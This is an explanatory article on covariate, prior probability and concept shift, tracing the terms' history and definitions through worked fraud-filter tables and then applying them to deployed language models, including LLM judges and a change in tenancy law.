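# Covariate, prior probability and concept shift in deployed language models

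## The three kinds of dataset shift and where they came from

Dataset shift is a difference between the data a machine-learning model was trained on and the data it is used on. For example, a spam filter trained on last year's email may be used on this year's, or a diagnostic program built on one hospital's records may be used in another hospital. Researchers distinguish three kinds. In covariate shift, the inputs change but the correct answer for any given input stays the same, as when a spam filter receives different messages but each would still be classified the same way. In prior probability shift, often called label shift, the proportions of the answers change, for instance because a larger share of the messages is spam. In concept shift, the relation between input and answer changes, so that a message that used to count as harmless now counts as spam.

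The division into three kinds of shift was developed for classifiers, programs that assign each input to one of a fixed set of classes. Researchers and engineers now also use these terms for large language models, which answer requests in free text and which companies run for months while the requests, the world and the software all change. The definitions are exact only for classifiers, so any use of them for a language model has to start from the classifier definitions.

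### Inputs, labels and the matching assumption

In supervised learning, each training example pairs an input x, such as an email, a photograph or a set of blood measurements, with a label y, the correct answer for that input. The learning algorithm searches for a function f that returns the right label as often as possible, in the hope that f will also do well on inputs whose labels nobody knows yet.

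Probability makes the hope precise. Imagine an endless supply of pairs in which each pair (x, y) turns up with frequency P(x,y), the joint distribution. Adding up over the labels gives P(x), how often each input occurs. Adding up over the inputs gives P(y), how often each label occurs. Statisticians call P(x) and P(y) marginal distributions. The conditional distribution P(y|x) is how often each label occurs among the examples that have input x, and P(x|y) is how often each input occurs among the examples that have label y. Any joint distribution splits into a conditional and a marginal in two ways:

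P(x,y) = P(y|x) P(x) = P(x|y) P(y)

Both equations hold for any data. Covariate shift and prior probability shift each occur when the marginal distribution in one of these products changes while the conditional distribution stays the same.

The learner wants a small risk, meaning a small average loss over the whole joint distribution. For a classifier that pays 1 for each mistake and 0 for each correct answer, the risk is just the probability of a mistake:

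R(f) = Σ L(y, f(x)) P(x,y), summed over all pairs (x, y)

The learner doesn't have access to all of P(x,y), so it estimates R(f) by averaging the loss over its training examples. This estimate is good for the distribution in use only if that distribution is the same as the one that produced the training examples. Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues observe in *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (2009) that textbook methods assume the two distributions are the same, and that probably any real-world data analysis violates this assumption, for reasons that range from biased experimental design to test conditions that nobody can reproduce.

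### The definitions

Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, collected the definitions then in circulation, found that they conflicted, and proposed a single set. Dataset shift, in their usage, is any difference at all between the joint distribution in training and the joint distribution in use. To divide it further they bring in causes. In what they call an X→Y problem, the input causally determines the label. Their example is credit card fraud, where the behaviour of the card's user determines whether there is fraud. In a Y→X problem the label causally determines the input, as a disease produces the symptoms from which a doctor infers it. They write the joint distribution as P(y|x)P(x) for X→Y problems and as P(x|y)P(y) for Y→X problems, and the definitions follow:

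- Covariate shift appears only in X→Y problems. P(y|x) is the same in training and in use, and P(x) differs.
- Prior probability shift appears only in Y→X problems. P(x|y) is the same in training and in use, and P(y) differs.
- Concept shift in an X→Y problem means that P(y|x) differs and P(x) is the same. In a Y→X problem it means that P(x|y) differs and P(y) is the same.

Their toy examples use a single number as the input. For covariate shift, the training inputs cluster around −2 and 2 and the inputs in use cluster around −1 and 1, but in both cases the label is almost always 1 for inputs above zero and almost always 0 for inputs below. For prior probability shift, each class keeps the same cluster while the share of class 1 rises from 50 to 70 percent. For concept shift, the inputs stay where they were but the rule changes, so that the label is now 1 for inputs between −2 and 2. An input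 of 3, for example, moves from class 1 to class 0.

Covariate shift changes P(x) but leaves P(y|x) the same, so it would not harm a model that had P(y|x) exactly right everywhere, as Amos Storkey points out in the opening chapter of the 2009 volume. Real models are approximations that fit best where their training data were plentiful, and a change in P(x) can produce more inputs from regions where they fit less well.

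Concept shift occurs when the definition of a label changes with time or place. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of an online textbook on deep learning, gives as examples the diagnostic criteria for mental illness, job titles, and the names for soft drinks across the United States.

In the remaining case, both factors change: P(y|x) and P(x) in an X→Y problem, or P(x|y) and P(y) in a Y→X problem. Moreno-Torres and colleagues include it for completeness. They say the literature passes it over because such shifts are rarer than the others and so hard "that we currently consider them impossible to solve". That can only mean impossible without fresh labels, because anyone with enough newly labelled examples can retrain. They give no count to support the claim of rarity, and it is hard to reconcile with their own remarks on adversaries. They also say that spammers, fraudsters and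 intruders adapt to the classifiers used to catch them, and that this tends to produce dataset shift of the general kind.

An example in the textbook chapter shows how the classification of a shift depends on the choice of causal direction. A lender finds that applicants in Oxford shoes repay their loans and applicants in sneakers default, and starts to lend by footwear. Soon every applicant wears Oxfords, but their creditworthiness has not improved. The share of defaulters, P(y), has not changed, while P(x|y), the shoes that each type of borrower wears, has. In a Y→X problem, this is concept shift. But P(x) has also changed, and so has P(y|x), since Oxfords no longer indicate repayment. In an X→Y problem, Moreno-Torres and colleagues call the same change impossible.

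Some restriction on how the data may change is unavoidable, however the kinds of shift are defined. In the textbook chapter's example, all the cats become dogs and all the dogs become cats, but the photographs stay the same. Nobody could detect this change from the photographs alone.

### One example in four tables

A hypothetical filter predicts whether a message is fraud or fine (y) from one feature, whether it contains a link (x). In the training data, one message in five is fraud, and 80 percent of the fraudulent messages and 10 percent of the fine ones contain a link. Multiplying P(y) by P(x|y) gives the joint distribution. For example, the share of messages that are fraud and contain a link is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16.

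**Training**

| | Link | No link | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 0.160 | 0.040 | 0.200 |
| Fine | 0.080 | 0.720 | 0.800 |
| Total | 0.240 | 0.760 | 1 |

So P(link) is 0.24, and the probability that a message with a link is fraud is 0.16/0.24, or 0.67.

If fraud grows to half of all messages but senders keep their habits, fraudsters still put links in 80 percent of their messages and honest senders in 10 percent.

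**Prior probability shift**

| | Link | No link | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 0.400 | 0.100 | 0.500 |
| Fine | 0.050 | 0.450 | 0.500 |
| Total | 0.450 | 0.550 | 1 |

Links now appear in 45 percent of messages, and the probability that a message with a link is fraud is 0.40/0.45, or 0.89. That probability has risen even though no sender writes differently.

Under covariate shift, the share with links rises to the same 45 percent, but the probability of fraud stays at 0.67 given a link and about 0.05 (0.04/0.76) given no link.

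**Covariate shift**

| | Link | No link | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 0.300 | 0.029 | 0.329 |
| Fine | 0.150 | 0.521 | 0.671 |
| Total | 0.450 | 0.550 | 1 |

The bottom row is identical to the one under prior probability shift, but the fraud rate is about 0.33 here, compared with 0.5 there.

In the concept shift example, the share of messages with links stays at 0.24, but a message is now fraud with probability 0.2 whether or not it has a link.

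**Concept shift**

| | Link | No link | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 0.048 | 0.152 | 0.200 |
| Fine | 0.192 | 0.608 | 0.800 |
| Total | 0.240 | 0.760 | 1 |

The row and column totals all match the training table, and only the values in the individual cells have changed. This table therefore satisfies both definitions of concept shift, the one for X→Y problems and the one for Y→X problems.

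The quantities that the definitions mention, worked out for each table, are these:

| | Training | Prior probability shift | Covariate shift | Concept shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(fraud) | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| P(link) | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.24 |
| P(fraud given link) | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.20 |
| P(fraud given no link) | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| P(link given fraud) | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.24 |
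| P(link given fine) | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.24 |

We can see from these numbers why someone would tie the definitions to causes. If the sender's intention comes first and leads to the message, this is a Y→X problem, and the natural parameters are the fraud rate, P(link given fraud) and P(link given fine). Prior probability shift changes only the fraud rate. To produce the covariate shift table, all three would have to change by amounts that happen to keep the probability of fraud at 0.67 given a link and 0.05 given no link, which would be a remarkable coincidence. In an X→Y problem, the natural parameters are P(link), P(fraud given link) and P(fraud given no link). Covariate shift then changes only P(link), and prior probability shift is the one that requires a coincidental change in all three.

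The direction of causation can itself be disputed. Moreno-Torres and colleagues classify card fraud as X→Y, but it could equally be Y→X, where the theft of a card leads to the purchase of three televisions in an afternoon.

Their word "only" is also too strong, because the make-up of a dataset can change without any change in the world. If a router in front of the message filter forwards every message with a link and about 39 percent of the rest, the filter's inputs match the covariate shift table exactly. This holds whether intentions cause links or links cause fraud, because the router selects messages only by whether they have a link. An analyst who assembles a test set from equal numbers of fraudulent and fine messages, each drawn at random from its class, gets the prior probability shift table, again regardless of causes. The textbook chapter's position is more workable. It defines covariate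 shift and label shift by their formulas alone and uses causal direction as a guide to which to assume, with covariate shift the natural assumption where x causes y and label shift where y causes x.

It adds that covariate shift and prior probability shift can occur together. Suppose every fraudulent message had a link and no legitimate message did. A link would then always indicate fraud, whatever the fraud rate. A rise in fraud from 20 to 50 percent would change P(x) and P(y) but leave P(y|x) and P(x|y) the same, so it would be both kinds of shift at once. This happens whenever the input fully determines the label.

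### Where the terms came from

The three ideas have separate ancestries, which explains a good deal about the names.

The oldest line of work concerns selection bias, and the economist James Heckman gave it its most famous treatment in 1979. A lender learns whether an applicant repays only if it approved the loan. A model fitted to the approved applicants therefore describes a selected group, and the selection may depend on factors related to repayment that are missing from the lender's records. As Moreno-Torres and colleagues explain, Heckman used two linear equations, one for the outcome and one for selection, with normally distributed errors that could be correlated with each other. The procedure first fits the selection equation and uses it to compute for each person the ratio λ = φ(z)/Φ(z), where z is the person's predicted selection score and φ and Φ are the density and the cumulative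 distribution of the standard normal. It then fits the outcome equation with λ as an extra variable. The ratio is large for people who were unlikely to be selected according to the selection equation. If they were selected anyway, something unrecorded probably helped them, and λ stands in for it. In practice, the correction has little power when the same features drive both equations, because λ then nearly duplicates what the outcome equation already contains.

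Moreno-Torres and colleagues treat selection bias as a cause of dataset shift rather than a kind of it. Selection that ignores both x and y produces no shift. Selection that depends on x alone can produce covariate shift, selection that depends on y alone can produce prior probability shift, and selection that depends on both can produce any of the three kinds. Selection can thin out parts of a population, but it cannot add inputs to the training set that never occur in that population, so some covariate shifts cannot come from selection.

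Concept drift, the older name for concept shift, comes from 1980s artificial intelligence research on programs that learn one example at a time. Schlimmer and Granger (1986), in *Beyond incremental processing*, used weather to illustrate the problem. A low barometer reading doesn't always mean rain, which is noise. But for months after a volcanic eruption, good indicators of rain may become bad ones and bad ones good, which is drift. When a prediction fails, the learner has to determine whether the cause is noise or drift. Their program, STAGGER, did this using counts of how often each candidate rule had succeeded and failed. In one test, they changed the definition of a single concept twice, from "red and squarish" to "small or circular" and then to "blue or green". Performance dropped immediately after each change, but the program arrived at an explicit statement of the current rule in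 all three phases.

Widmer and Kubat (1996), in *Learning in the Presence of Concept Drift and Hidden Contexts*, argued that concepts drift because they depend on a context hidden from the learner. In the technical report that preceded the paper, they remark that mild weather means something different in Siberia and in Central Africa. Their working example is a system that learned when a computer in a cluster was overloaded and should pass on some of its jobs. The correct answer depended on how much disk, processor and memory the jobs used, but the system had access only to the queue lengths. When the mix of jobs changed, the same queue lengths called for a different answer.

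Whether an event is concept shift or covariate shift depends partly on what someone chose to include in x, though the formal definitions don't make this obvious. If the system had been able to see the mix of work, the rule linking its inputs to the right answer would have stayed fixed, and the change would have been covariate shift.

Widmer and Kubat proposed a family of algorithms that rely only on a window of recent examples, shrink the window when drift seems likely, and store old descriptions in case an old context returns. One sign of drift was a fall in the program's accuracy, which it could measure because, in the setting they studied, the correct answer arrives immediately after every prediction. They also report that theorists had found drift impossible to track if there is no restriction on how concepts may change. For example, no learner can track a concept that flips at random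 between "always yes" and "always no" after every example.

The statistician Hidetoshi Shimodaira introduced the term "covariate shift" in 2000. "Covariate" is the usual word in statistics for an explanatory variable. In the sentence that Moreno-Torres and colleagues quote, Shimodaira mentions only that the density of x differs between the observed data and the data on which predictions will be evaluated. Later definitions also explicitly state the second condition, that P(y|x) remains unchanged.

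Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, addressed changed priors with case-control studies in mind. In these studies, researchers recruit equal numbers of people with and without a disease, so half the people in the classifier's training data are ill. Outside the study the share might be tiny, and usually nobody knows it in advance, so Saerens and colleagues set out to estimate it and correct the classifier's outputs to match. They assumed that the measurements within each class have the same distribution as before, which matches the modern definition of prior probability shift, though they did not use that term. They considered this assumption reasonable when the training examples were picked only by their label and never by x.

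A 2009 volume edited by Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues used the term "dataset shift" for the whole subject. Storkey's chapter lists six kinds, including the familiar simple covariate shift and prior probability shift. Sample selection bias arises when some process, often unknown, keeps certain examples out of the training data. Imbalanced data are a shift that the designer introduces on purpose, for example by discarding most of a very common class to make training easier. Domain shift is a change in measurement or description, as when two cameras record the same scene in different colours. Source component shift occurs when the data come from several sources whose proportions change.

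Concept shift is missing from that list. Moreno-Torres and colleagues note its absence and add it from the drift literature, changing "drift" to "shift" to match the other terms. The three kinds were therefore grouped together only after each had been described.

### Names that still disagree

Researchers had complained about inconsistent terminology well before 2012. Kelly and colleagues had pointed out that "concept drift" was used both for what they called population drift and for other changes. *A Framework for Generating Data to Simulate Changing Environments* cites their work and says it will avoid the term. Moreno-Torres and colleagues found that the general problem went by "changing environments", "contrast mining", "fracture points" and several other names. They also found contradictory definitions of covariate shift. Cieslak and Chawla, the second of whom also co-wrote the unifying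 paper with Moreno-Torres, had used the term for a change in P(y|x), which the standard definition holds fixed.

The unifying paper itself contains two errors. Its concluding list defines prior probability shift as a change in P(y) with P(y|x) unchanged, whereas its formal definition has P(x|y) unchanged. One of its worked examples is also wrong. The inputs of two classes cluster around −1.5 and 1.5 in training, and in use the cluster at 1.5 has moved to 0.5. The paper presents this as covariate shift, with P(y|x) unchanged, but shows the best dividing line between the classes in a new place. If all mistakes are equally serious, the best label for an input is the more probable one given that input, so the line depends only on P(y|x) and cannot move unless P(y|x) changes.

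The textbook chapter defines covariate shift correctly, but its example does not fit the definition. A start-up developing a blood test for a disease of older men had samples from patients but few from healthy older men, so it took blood from university students as the healthy group. The chapter calls the result extreme covariate shift. But in the company's data, every sample with the marks of age came from a sick man, whereas among real older men many such samples would come from healthy ones. P(y|x) therefore differs between training and use, while covariate shift requires it to stay the same.

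The version of prior probability shift in the unifying paper's conclusion is alive today under the name of label shift. Taschin, Lazraq and colleagues (2025), in *The Distribution Shift Problem in Transportation Networks using Reinforcement Learning and AI*, who study programs that control traffic lights, define label shift as a change in P(y) with P(y|x) the same. They describe it as the same thing as covariate shift, but for the labels. The symmetry is only apparent. The label distribution is the average of P(y|x) over the inputs:

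P(y) = Σ P(y|x) P(x), summed over all inputs x

If P(y|x) stays fixed, P(y) can change only because P(x) changed. Label shift in this sense is covariate shift that also changes the proportions of the labels.

The fraud tables fall into different categories under the two definitions of label shift. The covariate shift table meets Taschin and colleagues' definition, because fraud rises from 20 to 33 percent while P(fraud given link) stays at 0.67. The prior probability shift table does not meet it, because P(fraud given link) rises to 0.89. Taschin and colleagues count any change in P(y|x) as concept shift, so under their definitions a rise in fraud by senders with unchanged habits, the standard case of label shift, is concept shift.

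The choice of definition also affects what a label shift implies about the inputs. If label shift raises fraud from 20 to 50 percent of messages, then under the standard definition, which holds P(x|y) fixed, 45 percent of messages now contain links. If P(y|x) were fixed instead, 73 percent of messages would have to contain links to produce that much fraud, and no change in the inputs could raise fraud above 67 percent, its rate among messages with links.

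*Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026), a set of lecture notes for students at Groningen, defines these shifts differently again. Feature shift, which the notes equate with covariate shift, is a change in the distribution of features while the distribution of labels stays the same, and label shift is the reverse. Both definitions compare only marginal distributions. By these definitions, neither the prior probability shift table nor the covariate shift table shows a feature shift or a label shift, because P(link) and P(fraud) both change in each table.

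The change that qualifies as label shift here is a form of concept shift. If links stay at 24 percent of messages and the probability of fraud given a link rises from 0.67 to 0.90, with everything else as in training, the fraud rate rises from 20 to about 26 percent while the distribution of inputs stays the same. When P(x) is fixed and P(y) changes, P(y|x) must change too, because P(x) and P(y|x) together determine P(y).

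The examples in the notes are better than the definitions. For feature shift, Valdenegro-Toro shows the model Claude a photograph of a bridge in Kyoto at increasing levels of blur and asks where it was taken. By the end, Claude answers Lake Como. The input changes while the right answer stays the same, which is covariate shift as most people define it. For label shift, the notes use the example of a cough, which was no great worry in ordinary times but suggested coronavirus during the pandemic. The disease became common and produced coughs as before, so a cough was more likely to indicate coronavirus. This is prior probability shift in the standard sense, but coughing also became more common during the pandemic, which the definition in the notes rules out.

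## What counts as an input and a label in a language model

A spam filter has an obvious input, the message, and an obvious label, spam or not spam, but a chatbot has no such obvious pair. To say that a chatbot has undergone covariate shift, we first have to decide what the input x and the label y are. There are at least four reasonable ways to define them, and the same event can count as different kinds of shift depending on the definition.

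### How a deployed model produces a reply

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the text of a very large corpus one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes this stage as fitting a probability distribution over text. Post-training then refines the model, partly through fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller and more selective set of examples, such as good replies to instructions.

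The company that deploys the model usually adds a system prompt, which contains standing instructions that users don't normally see. Many products also search a collection of documents for passages related to the request and add them to the input. The model receives these along with the user's prompt and any earlier turns of the conversation, and generates its response token by token.

### Four ways to choose x and y

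The choice closest to pretraining is to treat the text so far as the input x and the next token as the label y. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026) do this in *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*, where they treat text generation as a series of classifications over the whole vocabulary.

In the answer view, x is the prompt and y is the set of acceptable responses. In the grading view, x is the prompt together with the response, and y is the quality or safety grade the pair deserves. The grade usually comes from a person or an LLM judge, which is a language model that grades another model's outputs. The classifier view applies when someone uses the model to sort texts into classes, so x is a text and y is its class.

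| View | Covariate shift | Prior probability shift | Concept shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next token | Different texts, which continue as such texts always did | Some tokens become more common, but the texts before each token stay the same | The same text now continues differently |
| Answer | Different prompts, same acceptable responses to each | Hard to separate from covariate shift | The same prompt now has different acceptable responses |
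| Grading | Different prompts or different responses, same grade for each pair | A larger share of bad pairs, which look like the old bad pairs | The same response to the same prompt now deserves another grade |
| Classifier | Different texts, same class for each | A different mix of classes, each with the same kinds of text | The same text now belongs to another class |

Prior probability shift fits the first two views badly. Suppose the word "tariff" doubles in frequency. In the next-token view, this is prior probability shift only if the distribution of texts preceding any given token stays the same. But "tariff" is also part of the text that precedes later tokens, so the texts before "the" now contain it more often, and P(x|y) has changed. In the answer view, the prompt determines the set of acceptable responses, and prompts on different matters rarely share a set, so P(y) closely follows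 P(x). Almost any change in the prompts is therefore both covariate shift and prior probability shift, as happens whenever the input fully determines the label.

Kalai and colleagues give a formal link between the answer and grading views. They divide all plausible texts into a valid set V and an error set E, and define a classification problem called Is-It-Valid, in which the task is to tell which set a text belongs to. Any pretrained model can act as the classifier if we count a text as valid whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. They then prove that

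err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the share of the model's outputs that are wrong, err_iiv is the classifier's error rate, and δ measures how badly the model's probabilities are calibrated. A question about a person's birthday has two valid replies, the right date and "I don't know", and 364 wrong dates, so |V|/|E| is about 0.005. If the classifier is wrong 40 percent of the time and δ is 0.01, at least 78 percent of the birthday statements the model generates are wrong.

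The theorem can't be applied directly to monitoring, though, because its classification test is half valid texts and half errors picked uniformly at random. In a deployed system, the share of errors is different, and the errors are those to which the model assigns high probability. Both P(y) and P(x|y) therefore differ between the test and the deployment.

### One new law, classified four times

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, lists new laws among the shifts that language models face. Suppose that on 1 July a law raises the notice a landlord must give a tenant from 30 to 60 days, and tenants start asking a chatbot about it.

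In the next-token view, both factors change. People write new texts about the law, and "your landlord must give you at least" now tends to continue with "60" instead of "30".

In the answer view, the type of shift depends on the prompt. Some users mention the new law by name, and these new inputs change P(x). Others ask "How much notice must my landlord give me?", as tenants did in June, but the acceptable answer has changed, which is concept shift.

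In the grading view, the reply "30 days" to that question deserved a good grade on 30 June and a bad one the next day. The same question-reply pair has a new label, so this is also concept shift. Once the developer has updated the model to answer "60 days", there is covariate shift for the judge as well, because its inputs now contain a reply that they rarely contained before.

In the classifier view, suppose the model sorts incoming messages by topic to send each to the right help desk. The share of housing messages rises, and most of the extra ones are about a single law. A question about notice periods still counts as a housing question, so P(y|x) has stayed the same and this is covariate shift. It would be prior probability shift only if the extra housing messages had the same mix of subjects as the old ones.

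Under the answer view, if the system prompt states today's date, the date is part of x. The rule "before 1 July, 30 days; from 1 July, 60 days" then never changes, and the concept shift becomes a covariate shift towards later dates, although the model's answer is just as wrong as before.

### Several right answers

The classical definitions treat y as one label per example, but a prompt such as "Write me a story" has many acceptable responses. Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* that research on the uncertainty of language models mostly uses trivia questions with one right answer, while much real use consists of open-ended requests with several.

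If y is a reply written by a person, P(y|x) describes the habits of the writers. A company that hires new people to write its reference replies would change P(y|x), which the formula counts as concept shift even though nobody's idea of a good story has changed. The answer view avoids this problem by making the label the whole set of acceptable responses, but no one can write out that set for a story. In practice, someone has to grade individual responses, as in the grading view.

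The grade depends on who or what assigns it. *From Approximation to Emergence* writes the distribution behind a language-model benchmark as a product of three parts:

Q_eval = Q_prompt × Q_format × Q_score

The last factor covers the scoring rule, which may be an exact match with a reference answer, a human rating or the verdict of an LLM judge. Kalai and colleagues count "I don't know" as a valid response, but observe that most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and none for "I don't know". The same reply to the same prompt is therefore acceptable under one rule and a failure under the other. A team that switches between these rules creates concept shift in its graded data, even if the model, its users and the facts stay the same.

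### A shift away from what?

The starting point for the spam filter is last year's email. A language model has two possible starting points, its pretraining corpus and its fine-tuning data, and they can differ a great deal. A tenant's question in casual English may be common in the pretraining corpus but rare in the fine-tuning data.

Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2022), in *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP*, built a taxonomy that records where a shift occurs. They reviewed 449 papers, with 619 experiments, on how well language systems generalise. A shift can lie between:

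- the training data and the test data of a model
- the training data and the test data used in fine-tuning
- the pretraining data and the later training data
- the pretraining data and the test data, as when researchers prompt a pretrained model without training it further
- several of these pairs at once

A deployed chatbot usually belongs in the last group.

The taxonomy also sorts shifts by type. Covariate shift has its usual meaning, but "label shift" means that p(x) stays the same and p(y|x) changes. Hupkes and colleagues note that Moreno-Torres and colleagues call this concept shift. "Full shift" means that both change. "Multiple shifts" covers studies that compare more than two distributions. "Assumed shift" covers studies whose authors say that test and training data differ but neither check this nor cite research that supports it.

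This scheme has no separate category for classical label shift. In the message filter, fraud by senders with unchanged habits became more common. This altered both the share of messages with links and the probability of fraud given a link, so Hupkes and colleagues would have to call it a full shift. Someone who reads "label shift" in a paper on language models and uses a method that corrects class proportions may be applying it to a problem where the input distribution is the same but the right answers have changed.

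They also say that full shift can occur in language modelling because a change in p(x) translates directly into a change in p(y|x). They don't explain why, but one of their own phrases can illustrate how this can happen. "It doesn't run" is a complaint in a software review and praise in a mascara review. Suppose a corpus is half software reviews and half mascara reviews, and the phrase is equally common in both. Suppose also that "on" follows it 60 percent of the time in software reviews ("on my laptop") and never in mascara reviews. Across the corpus, "on" follows the phrase 30 percent of the time. If software reviews grow to 90 percent of the corpus, this rises to 54 percent, even though neither group of reviewers has changed how it writes. The effect disappears if the earlier text names the product, since x then shows which kind of review it is.

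Often nobody outside the developer can make the comparison. Hupkes and colleagues give the BIG-bench benchmark as an example of assumed shift. Several of its tasks are meant to measure generalisation, but the training data of the models tested on it are not public. Disclosing the corpus only partly solves the problem, because a large enough corpus contains a little of nearly everything. No one can set up a clean test of shift for a commercial chatbot, but *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) does so for a small model trained from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of stories that GPT-4 generated and that should contain no typing errors. The model's training data contained practically no typos, so the researchers could set the size of the shift by choosing what percentage of words to misspell.

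A company that runs a chatbot can use its logs to compare this month's prompts with last month's. This comparison is well defined, but it measures only change over time, so it would not reveal that a model had been badly matched to its users from the first day.

### Prompts hardly ever repeat

Testing for concept shift means comparing labels for the same input x in both periods. This is easy when x is a single feature, such as whether a message contains a link, because thousands of messages share each value. For a language model, x may be a two-hundred-word prompt together with a system prompt, a date and three retrieved passages. That exact input will probably never occur again, in which case there is no label from the second period to compare.

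*General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2026) shows that the difficulty lies in the definition of concept shift. A conditional probability P(y|x) has a definite value only for inputs that occur. If a deployed model receives inputs outside the support of the training distribution (the set of inputs with nonzero probability), the training value of P(y|x) at those inputs is arbitrary, and so is any measure of concept shift that averages over them.

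*From Approximation to Emergence* presents the same gap as an impossibility result. In the tenancy example, suppose no training text mentions the new law, which could require either 60 or 90 days' notice. The training data would be identical in both cases, so a learner that relies on those data alone gives the same answer in both and is wrong in at least one. Retrieval avoids this problem by including the text of the law in the input.

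Chen and Xia address this by comparing inputs that are close to each other instead of identical. They choose a distance between inputs, then use entropic optimal transport to pair the training inputs with the inputs in use, keeping the total distance low while deliberately blurring the pairs to some degree. For each pair, they measure how far apart the two label distributions are, and the average is their measure of concept shift. The blurring makes the pairing unique, so the measure is well defined even where the supports don't overlap.

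However, the method no longer quite measures concept shift. Suppose every training input is 0.4, every input in use is 0.6, and the rule in both periods is "no" below 0.5 and "yes" above. The method pairs 0.4 with 0.6, finds opposite labels and reports the largest possible concept shift, even though the rule hasn't changed. This is less likely when the paired inputs are close together, provided that close inputs have similar answers. That is a strong assumption for prompts, because "Must my landlord give notice?" and "Must I give my landlord notice?" use almost the same words but can have different answers. Chen and Xia tested the method on one enzyme dataset and two image datasets, where a useful distance measure is easier to find.

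Whether a change counts as covariate shift or concept shift in a language model depends on which prompts we judge to be alike. Suppose a question is asked in June and again in July, and the right answer has changed in between. This is concept shift if we treat the two prompts as the same input, and covariate shift if we treat them as different inputs.

The same judgment arises when software turns a prompt into a list of numbers. Lin and colleagues assume that the expected loss stays the same given the full text X and any relevant facts Z outside it, such as who wrote the text. In that sense there is only covariate shift. But a method that corrects for the shift works with h(X), the model's numerical representation of the text, which omits Z and loses some of X. Suppose a question has the answer "yes" in one region and "no" in another, and h(X) doesn't record the region. If 80 percent of those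 who ask come from the "yes" region in training and 30 percent in use, then P(yes) given h(X) falls from 0.8 to 0.3, which is concept shift in the representation even though the full data have only covariate shift.

Lin and colleagues bound the resulting error in an estimate of performance by

ρ · C_Y · C_D · σ · ν

The analyst can estimate two of the terms, σ and ν, from data. The first reflects how poorly the representation predicts the loss, and the second reflects how unevenly the training data must be reweighted to resemble the data in use. The other three describe how strongly the missing information affects the loss and the shift, and how closely those two effects are related. The analyst can't estimate these three from any amount of unlabelled data, so has to try plausible values. The bound is still useful because it replaces a single optimistic estimate with a worst case, but its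 reliability depends on which values the analyst considers plausible.

### The model writes part of the input

In the grading view, the input includes something that the system itself produced. The distribution of inputs is

P(prompt, response) = P(prompt) × P(response given prompt)

and the second factor is the deployed model. If the developer replaces the model, P(x) changes for the judge even if users send exactly the same prompts.

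This can make a measurement less accurate even when the correct grade for every pair stays the same. Suppose a judge grades 95 percent of short responses correctly and 70 percent of long ones. The old model gives long responses 20 percent of the time, so the judge is right in 90 percent of cases. The new model gives long responses 80 percent of the time, and the judge's accuracy drops to 75 percent. This is ordinary covariate shift for the judge, but in the answer view nothing has shifted, because the prompts and their acceptable responses have not changed.

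The prompts also soon change. *From Approximation to Emergence* describes how users adapt their prompts to the answers they get, and how automated judges influence the data for the next round of training. It compares tracking these changes to monitoring a dynamical system. The classical definitions of shift compare two distributions and don't treat either as a consequence of the model's own behaviour.

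### Does the prompt cause the response?

Causal direction offers some guidance on which shift to expect, with covariate shift more likely where x causes y and prior probability shift more likely where y causes x. *Causal Direction of Data Collection Matters* (Jin, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2021) sorts common language tasks by causal direction, based on whether x or y came first when people collected the data and whether the other was produced from it.

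Summarisation is causal, because someone reads an article and then writes the summary. So are parsing and information extraction. Predicting the sentiment of a review is anticausal, because the reviewer's opinion gave rise to the text. Other tasks can be causal or anticausal, depending on how the data were collected. In the Natural Questions dataset, people typed a search query and an annotator then found the answer, so question answering on these data is causal. In SQuAD, the annotators began with a passage and made up questions to fit it, so the same task is anticausal.

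Jin and colleagues reason from the principle of independent causal mechanisms, which holds that the process that generates a cause carries no information about the process that turns it into an effect. If x causes y, extra unlabelled inputs should provide no information about P(y|x), so semi-supervised learning, which uses such inputs, should help little. Adapting a model to a new domain should work better, because P(y|x) should stay the same when P(x) changes. They expect the reverse for anticausal tasks, where y causes x.

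They compared these predictions with published results:

| Technique | Causal tasks | Anticausal tasks | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-supervised learning | +0.04 on average (55 results) | +1.70 (50 results) | 0.011 |
| Domain adaptation | +5.18 (22 results) | +1.26 (11 results) | 0.023 |

Both differences are in the direction Jin and colleagues predicted, but the evidence is only suggestive. For semi-supervised learning on causal tasks, the standard deviation was 4.23, over a hundred times the average gain. Many of the causal tasks have structured or free-text outputs, while the anticausal tasks tend to be classification, so something other than causation could explain the gap. Jin and colleagues also warn of selection bias. The adaptation result is ambiguous too, because a large gain may just mean that the unadapted model did badly in the new domain.

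They also ran a more controlled test. They encrypted English sentences by replacing each letter with the one thirteen places later in the alphabet, and added noise only to the text that served as the effect. Semi-supervised learning raised the score for recovering the cause from the effect by 38 points, on a scale that measures overlap with the correct text, and the score for predicting the effect by 2 to 4 points. The anticausal models started from much lower scores and had more room to improve, but the gap is very large. Natural translations showed a weaker pattern. For five of six sets of sentence pairs, a description of the data in the causal order was shorter, as the principle predicts. It was longer for the sixth set, translations from French into English.

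For a chatbot, the prompt comes before the response, so the answer view looks causal. The acceptable response depends on the question and the facts, and neither depends on the response. Covariate shift and concept shift are therefore the natural candidates, and prior probability shift fits awkwardly. The grading view is also causal if the grade is someone's judgment after reading the exchange.

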